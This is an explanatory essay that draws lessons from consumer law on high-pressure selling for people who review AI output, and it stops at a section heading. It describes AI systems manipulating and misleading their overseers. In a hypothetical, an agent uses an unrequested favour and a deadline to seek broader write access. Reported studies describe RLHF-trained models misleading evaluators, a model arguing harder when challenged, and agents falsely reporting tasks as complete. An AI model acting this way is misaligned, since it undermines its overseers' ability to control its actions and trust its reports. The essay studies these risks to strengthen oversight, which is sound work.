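# What consumer protection law on high-pressure sales teaches about protecting people who review AI output

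## People who review AI output and the law on high-pressure selling

In human review of AI output, a person approves, rejects or corrects what an AI system produces. Companies use it to control software that acts on its own, and some laws require it. It depends on the person being able to tell good output from bad, which gets harder when the output includes a fluent argument for approving it.

For decades, consumer law has dealt with a situation similar to reviewing AI output. A person at home, unprepared and with no other offer to compare, faces a salesperson who has given the same pitch hundreds of times. Lawmakers wrote rules for these sales, and researchers later measured what some of the rules achieved. Anyone who builds or judges a review process can draw on both the rules and the research, as far as the two situations are alike.

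### Who the reviewers are

A reviewer, or AI overseer, is anyone who approves, rejects or corrects an AI system's output or request. Reviewers' jobs vary widely. An engineer may supervise a software agent (an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line) and approve the steps it may not take alone. A rater marks the better of two answers to the same question. Developers then train the model towards the answers that raters prefer, so a rater's mistake can affect the model's later output. An official in a benefits office signs off an AI recommendation, which turns it into a decision about somebody's income.

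Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people assigned by an organisation monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. Oversight counts as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. That requires a person with enough understanding to notice that something is wrong and enough power to stop it, so merely having someone in the loop is not enough. An organisation that gives people responsibility without that power creates an illusion of control.

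The same framework separates real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer checking whether accuracy declines across thousands of reports. Reviewers work in real time, which exposes them to approval fatigue, a fall in attention from approving many requests in a row.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation from 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, for example those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do so must be in a position to:

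- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide against using the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the article also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

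These duties do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

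The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready on time. Most of the standards are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have since published only one standard, on quality management. So there is no official standard for judging whether oversight is "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also finds that, for testing purposes, it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer has really recognised automation bias.

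Article 14 also does little about pressure. Its remedy for over-reliance is that the reviewer should stay aware of the tendency, and it sets no specific limit on how a system may present the case for its own output. Consumer law went much further by regulating the sales pitch.

### A request for write access

The running example is an online retailer that uses a software agent to clean up its customer database. The agent can read the records but not change them. Partway through the job, it asks an engineer for write access, which would let it alter and delete records, and gives three paragraphs of reasons.

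In the first paragraph, the agent reports that it has found 4,100 pairs of duplicate records and, along the way, repaired a sales report that nobody had asked it to repair. In the second, it explains that merging the duplicates requires write access, which it presents as a modest extension of the read access the engineer granted that morning. In the third, it mentions that the retailer's catalogue goes out at six that evening and that a customer will get two copies for every duplicate that remains. There are two buttons below the text, one to approve and one to refuse.

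Every sentence in the request could be true, and approving it could be the right decision. Approval could also be a bad mistake, because a faulty merge can destroy order histories and write access would include records unrelated to the duplicates. The engineer cannot tell which from the three paragraphs alone.

The request is persuasive output, meaning AI output that moves the reviewer towards a decision, whether by good reasons or by other means. The term does not imply wrongdoing. A wrongful approval is the approval of a request that deserved refusal, and a wrongful refusal is the refusal of a request that deserved approval. Wrongful refusals also do harm, because an engineer who refuses everything makes the agent useless. A protection therefore has to help the engineer tell the two kinds of request apart. Making the engineer more suspicious of every request is easy but achieves much less.

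### How high-pressure selling works

Much of the record on high-pressure selling comes from American hearings around 1970. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, collects testimony to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and sales scripts from Senate hearings in 1968. Many of the witnesses were consumer advocates and state officials who wanted new rules, and Sovern calls the record murky on how common the abuses were. It is more useful for understanding how the tactics worked.

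The first source of pressure is surprise, because the seller chooses the moment and often hides the purpose of the visit. The FTC's *Cooling-Off heats up* (2012) describes encyclopedia salesmen who got through the door by claiming to conduct "educational surveys". Other sellers posed as building inspectors. The householder hasn't thought about encyclopedias that day, has no budget for them and hasn't prepared a refusal.

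Favours also put pressure on buyers, because people feel that they owe something in return for a gift, even one they never asked for. A legal aid director from Peoria, Illinois, described a salesman who arrived with a five-dollar cheque, asked only to be let in, and then sat down and sold a vacuum cleaner. The visit itself can work as a favour, since the seller has taken the trouble to come and the buyer behaves as a host. A concession can work the same way, because when the seller accepts the refusal of a large request and makes a smaller one, the buyer feels a duty to concede something too. Hoeppner (2012), in *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection*, adds that the second request looks smaller than it is because the buyer compares it with the first.

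Small commitments lead to larger ones because people like to act consistently with what they have already done. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. Maryland's attorney general gave the Senate a camera company's script that uses it. The salesman names a price of $9.97 a year and gets the customer to agree that this fits the budget. He then mentions, as an afterthought, that other customers found it tedious to drag out such a small sum, and asks whether this customer could send $9.97 a month instead and finish in 15 months. The total is about $150 either way, but a customer who agreed to about $10 a year now owes about $10 a month. The salesman next asks about the colour of the album. Sellers also adapted the technique to the law. Hoeppner cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who found that sales organisations responded to cooling-off rules by having customers fill in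 the contract themselves, because people are more likely to stand by what they have written by hand.

False deadlines take away buyers' time to think. In 1970 a federal appeals court upheld FTC findings that agents of the publisher P.F. Collier & Son had falsely presented an encyclopedia deal as a limited-time offer for a select group. A softer version is a discount that the seller cannot honour if he has to come back. In the FTC's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (1995), Iowa's justice department reported that door-to-door sellers rarely give buyers a day to think and then return to close the sale.

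Some sellers don't accept a refusal. One witness, Christian White, turned down a magazine salesman twice, and each time the man started his pitch over. White signed to get him out of the house. A customer can leave a shop, but as a law student told the FTC, a customer at home who walks out of the back door still has a salesman in the living room.

Several of these tactics involve no lie. The camera salesman stated his price correctly at every stage, so a law against false statements would not apply to him. This is one reason lawmakers went beyond fraud and began to regulate how salespeople deal with customers.

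### Four families of rules

Door-to-door sales regulation governs how sellers approach people uninvited away from the seller's usual place of business, whether at the door, by phone or in the street. Green River, Wyoming, passed an early ban on uninvited sales calls at private homes in 1931, and many other towns copied it. Later rules made sellers identify themselves and their purpose at the start, or let households refuse calls in advance. The regulation is meant to spare people a pitch at a time and place they did not choose. The FTC (2012) recounts that the complaints behind its 1972 rule included deceptive ways of getting through the door, high-pressure tactics, misrepresentation, high prices for poor goods, and the nuisance of the uninvited caller.

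A cooling-off period gives the buyer time after signing to cancel, and the deal stands if the buyer does nothing. Sovern traces the American version to Britain, where an official committee on consumer protection recommended the idea in 1962 and Parliament adopted it in 1964 for hire purchase, a form of buying on instalments. Michigan followed in 1965, and the FTC's rule gave buyers across the United States three business days to cancel. Lawmakers wanted the effect of the sales pitch to wear off and buyers to have a chance to compare prices. According to *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* (2015), government advisers gradually stopped defending these periods on traditional consumer protection grounds and came to treat them as a correction for behavioural biases.

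The default, meaning what happens if the buyer does nothing, matters a lot. Under a cooling-off period, the contract stands unless the buyer cancels it. Hoeppner proposes the reverse default. Under such a rule, called an opt-in confirmation, the contract lapses unless the buyer confirms it later, away from the seller. A deferral period applies earlier, as a compulsory wait after the pitch before the deal can be concluded.

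The third family deals with cancellation friction, the steps, time and argument a person must get through to say no or to leave. The FTC lists "inappropriate roadblocks to obtaining refunds" among the abuses in home sales, including sellers who disappear before the buyer notices the fraud. When White tried to cancel his magazines, he found that the company's office address was fake, and when he threatened to stop payment, he received threats to his credit rating. Later, customers could join online subscriptions with a click but had to telephone to leave. A US law of 2010 requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges, and since 2022 Germany has required a cancellation button on websites that sell subscriptions. These rules exist because a right to say no is of little use if exercising it takes too much time and effort.

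Bans on dark patterns are the newest family of these laws. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a bright "accept" button beside a refusal in faint grey type. The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. Paper documents could mislead in similar ways. Maryland's attorney general showed the Senate a purchase order for camera equipment headed "Public Relations Report". The EU's Digital Services Act now forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, and California's privacy law does not recognise consent obtained through a dark pattern.

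Some laws also provide for someone to advise the buyer. Franchise regulation, for example, can require a person to get advice before signing. An independent adviser here is a third party, human or AI, who advises the person making the decision and gains nothing if that person agrees.

### Seller, buyer and legislator

In AI review, the model corresponds to the seller, the reviewer to the buyer, and the deploying organisation to the legislator. In the running example, the agent's three paragraphs are the pitch, the engineer's approval is the signature, and write access is the purchase. The retailer sets the rules, including when the agent may ask, how soon an approval takes effect, what happens if the engineer never answers, and what the approval screen looks like. It would have to set them even if Article 14 of the AI Act already applied, because tidying a customer database is not normally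 a high-risk use under the Act.

The comparison is between the reviewer's position and the customer's, and it doesn't require the model to want anything. A salesperson may push to earn a commission, while a model may produce a persuasive request only because its developers trained it on answers that people had approved.

The retailer sets the agent's rules as a legislator would, but it also put the agent to work and profits when the work gets done, so it has its own reasons to want approvals. Parliament had no such interest, since it earned nothing from hire purchase. But the retailer also has powers that no parliament had over salesmen. It can rewrite the agent's instructions overnight and keep a copy of every pitch.

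Those copies guard against a risk that the British committee described in its 1962 report. The committee wrote that an overbearing salesman may be as willing to deceive the finance house about what happened as he is to mislead the customer. A retailer that learns about its agent's requests only from the agent's own summaries is in the same position as the finance house.

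## How AI output puts pressure on a reviewer, and how a reviewer differs from a shopper

Suppose the engineer approves the request for write access and the approval turns out to be wrongful. The retailer has to know what went wrong to prevent another, and there are four possible causes.

| Problem | In the request for write access | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure in the moment | The catalogue goes out at six, and the agent has just done the engineer a favour by repairing the sales report. | Time, and a chance to decide away from the agent |
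| False or selective information | Some of the 4,100 "duplicates" may be different customers with the same name. The agent doesn't mention that a faulty merge destroys order histories. | A check of the facts that doesn't rely on the agent |
| Sheer volume | This is the engineer's sixtieth request since the morning. | Fewer requests |
| A confusing choice | One button grants the power to alter and delete every record, although the job concerns only the duplicates. | Narrower and clearer options |

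A remedy for one of these problems can be useless against another. An hour's wait would ease some of the pressure of the six o'clock deadline, but the engineer would still know no more about order histories. A longer warning about order histories would provide that information, but it would also give a tired person more to read.

### Pressure in the moment

Most of the evidence on how well AI persuades comes from experiments on political opinions. The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), later published in *Science*. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message by the same model. If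 the same holds for approvals, an engineer who can ask the agent questions is under more pressure than one who only reads its three paragraphs.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then compared AI with skilled people over 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The people included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. The advantage extended to what people did with their money. In a final experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a canvasser raised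 it by about 7.

Much of that advantage came from speed and length. The AI answered within a second, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising with a coaching tool.

The doorstep seller's methods seem to matter less here. In the 2025 experiments, some psychological techniques, such as framing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

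*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who were checking a model's work. When they challenged its analysis, the model argued harder instead of reconsidering. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it flooded users with data and analyses they hadn't requested. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concludes in an article from MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", but that goes further than the evidence. The education researcher Stephen Downes points out that the model was the 2023 version of GPT-4, and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. If it had none, defending the analysis was not obviously a fault. The study does show that asking a model to justify itself, as conscientious reviewers do, can lead to more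 persuasion.

### False or selective information

In the 2025 experiments, instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked best. It made them 27% more persuasive than a bare instruction to persuade, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. But it also made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. When the researchers combined the features that increased persuasion most, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

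The false claims themselves don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people. A model told to produce many facts may make false claims because it runs short of true ones.

Listeners in the 2026 experiments rarely noticed inaccurate claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. So an engineer reviewing AI output can't rely on a feeling that something is wrong.

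The effects also lasted longer than a typical cooling-off period. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the shift in opinion remained. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. The three days that American buyers get may be enough for the pressure of a false deadline to fade, but someone who has accepted a false fact will probably still believe it.

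Selective information can sway people without any false statement. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. With a search engine that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot came with open labelling and a warning, 55.5% chose a sponsored title, a decrease that could be due to chance. Most participants would rather have had a dollar than the book they chose, so they had little reason to look closely.

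An engineer has more reason to look and can query the database to test what the agent reports. Developers seem to need such checks. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 41% often saw an agent report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

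### Training on human approval

The models in these experiments had instructions to persuade. The retailer's agent has no such instructions, but its training may also have pushed it towards persuasion. Developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict raters' preferences, then use its scores to train the first model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the training favours that kind.

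*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can learn to mislead reviewers without anyone intending it. Thirty-five evaluators each had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it. Evaluators approved more of the model's output after RLHF, although it was hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. The trained model learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and its programs were harder to read.

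The result has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reported serious faults in the experiment's code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Under those conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but has almost no way to learn to give correct ones. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repaired one of the two versions of the reading task and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or re-run the programming task, where the cuts were less severe.

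So the figures of 24 and 18 points are poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. The faulty experiment still illustrates what can go wrong when the judge has no access to the facts. An engineer who approves a merge without opening the customer records is in much the same position as that reward model. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that careless approvals may feed back into training and reinforce the behaviour that produced them. They argue this from earlier research and do not measure it.

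### Sheer volume

The best evidence on volume comes from coding agents, which stop to ask permission before they run a command or change a file. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless. An experiment the company ran with 1,053 paid testers is more telling. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

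Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing the requests with its own automatic check. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake had no consequences for them. That may explain why so few refused, but it doesn't explain the decline, because the stakes were equally low throughout a session.

Studies of working developers support this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 107 more about permission requests. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so the retailer's request for write access would probably get a closer look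 than most.

Neither careful review nor knowledge of the danger seems to protect people much. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes often approve at least one type of agent action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers allowed for how much they used agents. The reason can't be determined from the survey, but the results give little support to the idea that telling people about past accidents makes them careful.

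Volume is also a problem when a reviewer has just one large output to check. In the same survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with what agents produce. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check the grades on 82 AI-graded student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective.

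Many users turn off the permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting with "dangerously" in its name that disables all of them. A quarter of interactive sessions now start in a mode that bypasses the requests. Adding another prompt may therefore fail to protect reviewers, because they may turn that off too.

### A confusing choice

A calm, well-informed and rested reviewer can still approve the wrong thing because it is unclear what the button does. The engineer may believe approval covers only the 4,100 pairs, when it covers the whole database and has no end date.

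Permission rules in coding agents show how easily this happens. Users can tell Claude Code to stop asking about a certain kind of command, and many have exempted every command that runs a Python program. A Python program can do almost anything on the machine, so Anthropic considers this rule practically equivalent to allowing every command, even though it looks limited.

Letting people write their own rules in advance, when nobody is rushing them, may protect them less than having them decide on each action as it comes up. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went further than they should have. People who decided case by case approved 40.3% of the excessive actions. People who first set four rules of their own had less protection overall. In the first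 round of the experiment, their rules and decisions blocked 25 percentage points less of the excess, though only 16 people in that round wrote rules. Salerno and colleagues note that participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide later. The experiment can't separate confusion from fatigue or inattention, so the evidence for this fourth problem is weaker than for volume. It does suggest that giving reviewers more settings is a poor substitute for making each choice clear.

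### How a reviewer differs from a shopper

Lawmakers designed the consumer rules for people who buy occasionally, at home, with their own money. Reviewers differ from these buyers in ways that make some of the rules' remedies more effective and others less so.

Reviewers should have training, which Gaube and colleagues count as part of oversight, and their employer pays them to review. Remedies that depend on someone taking the initiative therefore work better for reviewers than for shoppers. A shopper with a right to cancel has to remember it and act alone, whereas the retailer can tell its engineer to take a second look at every approval and set aside time for it. Engineers can also close a window more easily than a householder can remove a salesman, so rules against sellers who won't leave matter less for reviewers. Expertise gives less protection against persuasion itself. In the 2026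 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders shrank only from 7.0 to 5.4 points when the listener knew more about the issue. Some hospitals restrict sales visits from drug companies even though doctors are experts.

A reviewer may decide on dozens of requests in a morning, while a shopper makes far fewer purchases. Any remedy that adds a notice or a click to every decision is therefore weaker for reviewers, since people will soon deal with it as automatically as with the original request. Limits on how often a seller may approach become more effective when applied to an AI agent, because each request the agent doesn't make leaves the reviewer more attention for the others.

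Delay is also more disruptive for a reviewer than for a shopper. A family can easily wait three days for an encyclopedia, but an agent that waits three days for write access has stopped working on its task. Anthropic reports that business customers who replaced permission requests with its automatic check complete about 25% more code changes. That is a vendor's figure, and the customers who switched may have been more productive anyway, but some increase is believable. This disruption makes compulsory waits harder to justify as a general rule, though they remain practical for the few approvals that could do serious damage.

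Some of those approvals can't be undone. A buyer can return a vacuum cleaner, but nobody can recall customer data that an agent has sent to an outsider. For such actions, a right to cancel afterwards is nearly useless, and a waiting period beforehand is more useful than it is in doorstep sales. The retailer has some influence over which actions are irreversible. If it keeps a backup of the database, it can fix a bad merge in an afternoon instead of losing the order histories.

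Fines work on sellers because sellers want to keep their money. A model has no money to lose, so penalties can reach only the developer or the organisation that deploys it, which weakens every remedy that relies on deterrence. But retraining can change a model's behaviour directly, which consumer law can't do to a seller. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tests a method that labels training examples by how strict the evaluator is. The method cut the rate at which a model agreed with false statements from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, although the old behaviour persisted in three of the nine training runs. A rule that developers can turn into training may therefore work better on models than on salespeople, provided that somebody tests the result. The retailer usually can't retrain a model that it rents, but it can build some rules into the software around the model. For example, an approval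 system can reject a request that arrives at the wrong time, whereas a town that banned doorstep selling had to catch the sellers.

Models can also change their arguments faster than a sales force can. Sales organisations needed time to discover that customers who fill in their own contracts cancel less. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, instructing the model to be subtle reduced the share of shoppers who noticed any bias from 22.3% to 14.6%, though fewer shoppers then chose a sponsored book. A model's behaviour can also depend on the reviewer. With the training method just described, the model's errors increased again when the label indicated a lenient evaluator. Rules that ban particular phrases or tactics are therefore weaker against models, which can make the same case in other words. Limits on the length, speed and number of requests hold up better because they apply whatever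 the model argues.

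## Limiting when and how the AI system may approach the reviewer

The oldest rules against high-pressure selling limit who may call, at what hours and at which doors, whatever the pitch. A retailer can limit its agent's requests in much the same way. The evidence on such limits comes from householders, telephone customers and doctors, and varies a lot in quality.

### Bans and curfews on uninvited callers

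The town of Green River banned house-to-house selling in 1931. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, residents favoured the ban because many of them worked night shifts on the railroads and salesmen called while they were trying to sleep. Fuller Brush, which sold brushes door to door, won a court order against the ban. But in *Town of Green River v. Fuller Brush Co* (1933), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the town and let it punish house-to-house selling as a nuisance.

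Fuller Brush also looked for a way round the ban. Time magazine reported that after a Fuller Brush salesman was arrested, the company had householders sign a card inviting him to call again whenever he was in town, so that his next visit would formally be by invitation.

In 1951 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a similar ban in Alexandria, Louisiana. Some householders there had complained about rude salesmen, while others wanted no uninvited callers at all, however polite. The second objection also applies to review, because even an honest, harmless request takes some of the engineer's attention.

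American courts have since become more demanding, because they now give sales pitches some protection as free speech. Castle Rock, Colorado, barred commercial sellers from private property between 7 p.m. and 9 a.m., and a pest-control company sued. The Tenth Circuit struck down the curfew in *Aptive Environmental, LLC v. Town of Castle Rock, Colorado* (2020) because the town had not shown that it did much to protect residents' privacy or safety. The town had received 61 complaints about callers in 2017. Ten were about noncommercial callers after 7 p.m., whom the curfew exempted, and none were about commercial sellers after that hour. The curfew was in force that year, so the lack of complaints about late commercial sellers could also mean that it was working.

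The company made fewer than half as many sales per hour in Castle Rock as in the Denver area, where some of its best hours for reaching decision makers came after seven. The curfew may explain some of the difference, but the figures come from one seller's brief stay in one town, and the two markets may have differed in other ways.

The Colorado Municipal League's *Regulating door-to-door canvassing and commercial solicitation* now advises towns to have specific evidence of real harm before they restrict callers. The Wyoming towns of Cody and Powell have suspended their Green River rules, according to the Powell Tribune's *Death of a salesman ordinance*.

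Milder rules let sellers approach people but set conditions. Australian sellers must keep to permitted hours, say who they are and leave when asked, and households can put a "Do Not Knock" sticker on the door. But in *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread*, a 2026 review by Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, buyers reported that only 70.9% of salespeople had identified themselves. About 73% of First Nations respondents with a sticker still had sellers come to the door.

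Energy Consumers Australia's *Unsolicited selling and lead generation practices* (2025) proposes banning doorstep sales of solar panels and batteries, and the Consumer Action Law Centre's *ACCC releases blistering report on harms but falls short* calls for a ban on all unsolicited selling.

### Warning people of a visit and letting them refuse it

The best evidence on such rules comes from a field experiment with charity collectors. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, sent collectors to 7,668 households near Chicago in 2008 to raise money for either a well-regarded local children's hospital or a little-known out-of-state research centre. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob a day ahead that gave the hour of the visit. A third group got the same flyer with a box to tick if they did not want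 to be disturbed.

Without a warning, 41% of households opened the door. The flyer reduced this to about 37%, and the flyer with the box to about 32%. Between 10% and 12% of households ticked the box.

The plain flyer barely changed the share of households that gave, probably because some willing donors stayed home for the visit while some reluctant ones avoided it. The flyer with the box cut that share by 28% for the hospital and about 40% for the research centre, although the decrease is statistically significant only when the two charities are combined. The whole decrease was in gifts of $10 or less, while larger gifts held steady. Only one household in the experiment gave by post or online instead.

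A protection should reach people who give a few dollars to end a conversation, without affecting people who give $50 because they like the hospital, and the box did roughly that. Using a model fitted to the results, DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that refusing the hospital's collector in person felt as bad as losing $3.75, and that half of the donors would rather have avoided the visit. Both estimates depend on the model's assumptions, unlike the changes in door-opening and giving.

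The experiment suggests that unwanted approvals can be reduced without blocking the rest, but an approval differs from a gift in two ways. First, a gift to a hospital is rarely a mistake in the way a faulty merge is, so the experiment can't show whether people would get better at spotting bad requests. Second, the pressure in the experiment came from a person on the doorstep. In an article for Oxford University Press (2012), DellaVigna and colleagues expect similar results for other high-pressure appeals, such as telephone fundraising, but weaker ones for letters. A request on a screen is closer to a letter, except that the agent's work may stop until the engineer answers it.

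### Do-not-call registers

A do-not-call register lets people refuse all sales calls in advance. The American register opened in June 2003 and had more than 10 million numbers within four days. According to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* (2025), it now has 258.5 million.

The do-not-call register's effect on the number of calls is hard to determine. The FTC aimed to cut unwanted calls to registered people by 80%, but nobody had counted the calls beforehand. One survey found an 80% drop. GAO's *Telemarketing* (2005), an audit of the register for Congress, calls that figure questionable because people had to remember how many calls they had received at least three months earlier. Two surveys in which 87% and about 90% of registered people reported fewer calls are more believable, though they don't show how large the drop was.

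Results from other countries are similar. In the PDPC's *Consumer Survey on the DNC Registry 2014*, about seven in ten people in Singapore had noticed fewer marketing messages. The Australia Institute's *Go away, please* reports that Australians on their country's register received fewer calls than those who weren't. All of these results rely on what people remember. A retailer can easily avoid the FTC's problem by logging its agent's requests for a few weeks before it introduces a limit.

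Some of the calls probably went to other people. Goh, Hui and Png (2015), in *Privacy and Marketing Externalities*, compared American markets after the register took effect and found that each 1% increase in early registrations was associated with a 3.1% increase in later ones. The likely reason, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017), is that the people who signed up first had little interest in sales offers, so callers turned to those who remained, who were better prospects. Nobody observed the calls, so the shift is inferred from who signed up and when.

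The register also did little against callers who were willing to break the law. Internet telephony and automatic dialling made calls very cheap, and false caller IDs made the callers hard to trace. Monthly complaints to the FTC about illegal recorded calls rose from about 63,000 in late 2009 to more than 375,000 in fiscal 2017. They fell to about 92,000 in 2024 before rising to 133,000 in 2025. The FTC attributes part of the decrease to its legal action against the companies that carried the calls or supplied the dialling software. Telephone companies now also block or filter many calls before the phone rings.

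An AI agent can make requests even more cheaply than a dialling machine can make calls, so a rule that relies on the agent to limit itself has the same weakness as the register. The retailer should therefore enforce its limits in the system that delivers the requests.

A gap in the American rules lets a company call a registered person who bought something from it in the previous 18 months. Many consumers don't know this, or don't realise that a single purchase counts as a relationship, so they mistake the calls for violations. The agent's "modest extension" similarly relies on that morning's approval, but an approval for one step shouldn't make the next request any easier to send.

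### Doctors and drug company sales visits

The closest evidence on professionals comes from American teaching hospitals. Drug companies send representatives to promote particular medicines to doctors, and a number of these hospitals restricted such visits between 2006 and 2012. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) examined 19 of these hospitals in five states. It compared the prescriptions of 2,126 doctors before and after the restrictions with those of 24,593 similar doctors who faced no restrictions.

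Promoted drugs had an average market share of 19.3% before the restrictions. Afterwards, that share fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the comparison group, about a twelfth of its earlier level. The share of drugs that representatives didn't promote rose by 0.84 points. Limits on the seller's access therefore seem to change trained people's decisions, but only a little, perhaps because doctors also hear about medicines from journals, patients and colleagues.

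The details of the rules mattered more than their existence. Eleven centres limited gifts, restricted the representatives' access to the building and had a way of enforcing both rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of them, compared with one of the other eight centres, which each lacked at least one of these measures. The centres chose their own rules, though, so those with strict rules may have differed in other ways, such as how seriously their managers took the issue. In an article from Carnegie Mellon University, Larkin says the study "cannot definitively prove a causal link".

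Enforcement may matter because people forget the rules they work under. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco could describe their institution's policy. Engineers will probably do no better if they have to remember what the agent may ask for and when.

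Part of the effect may not carry over to AI. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* (2026), a review of research on drug promotion, concludes that the personal relationship with the representative is still the main influence on what doctors intend to prescribe, even where companies also use digital channels. An AI agent doesn't buy the engineer meals and has usually worked with them for only a few hours. Restricting its requests would therefore remove less of this kind of pressure, and most of the benefit would have to come from fewer interruptions and less one-sided argument.

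### What the agent may send, and when

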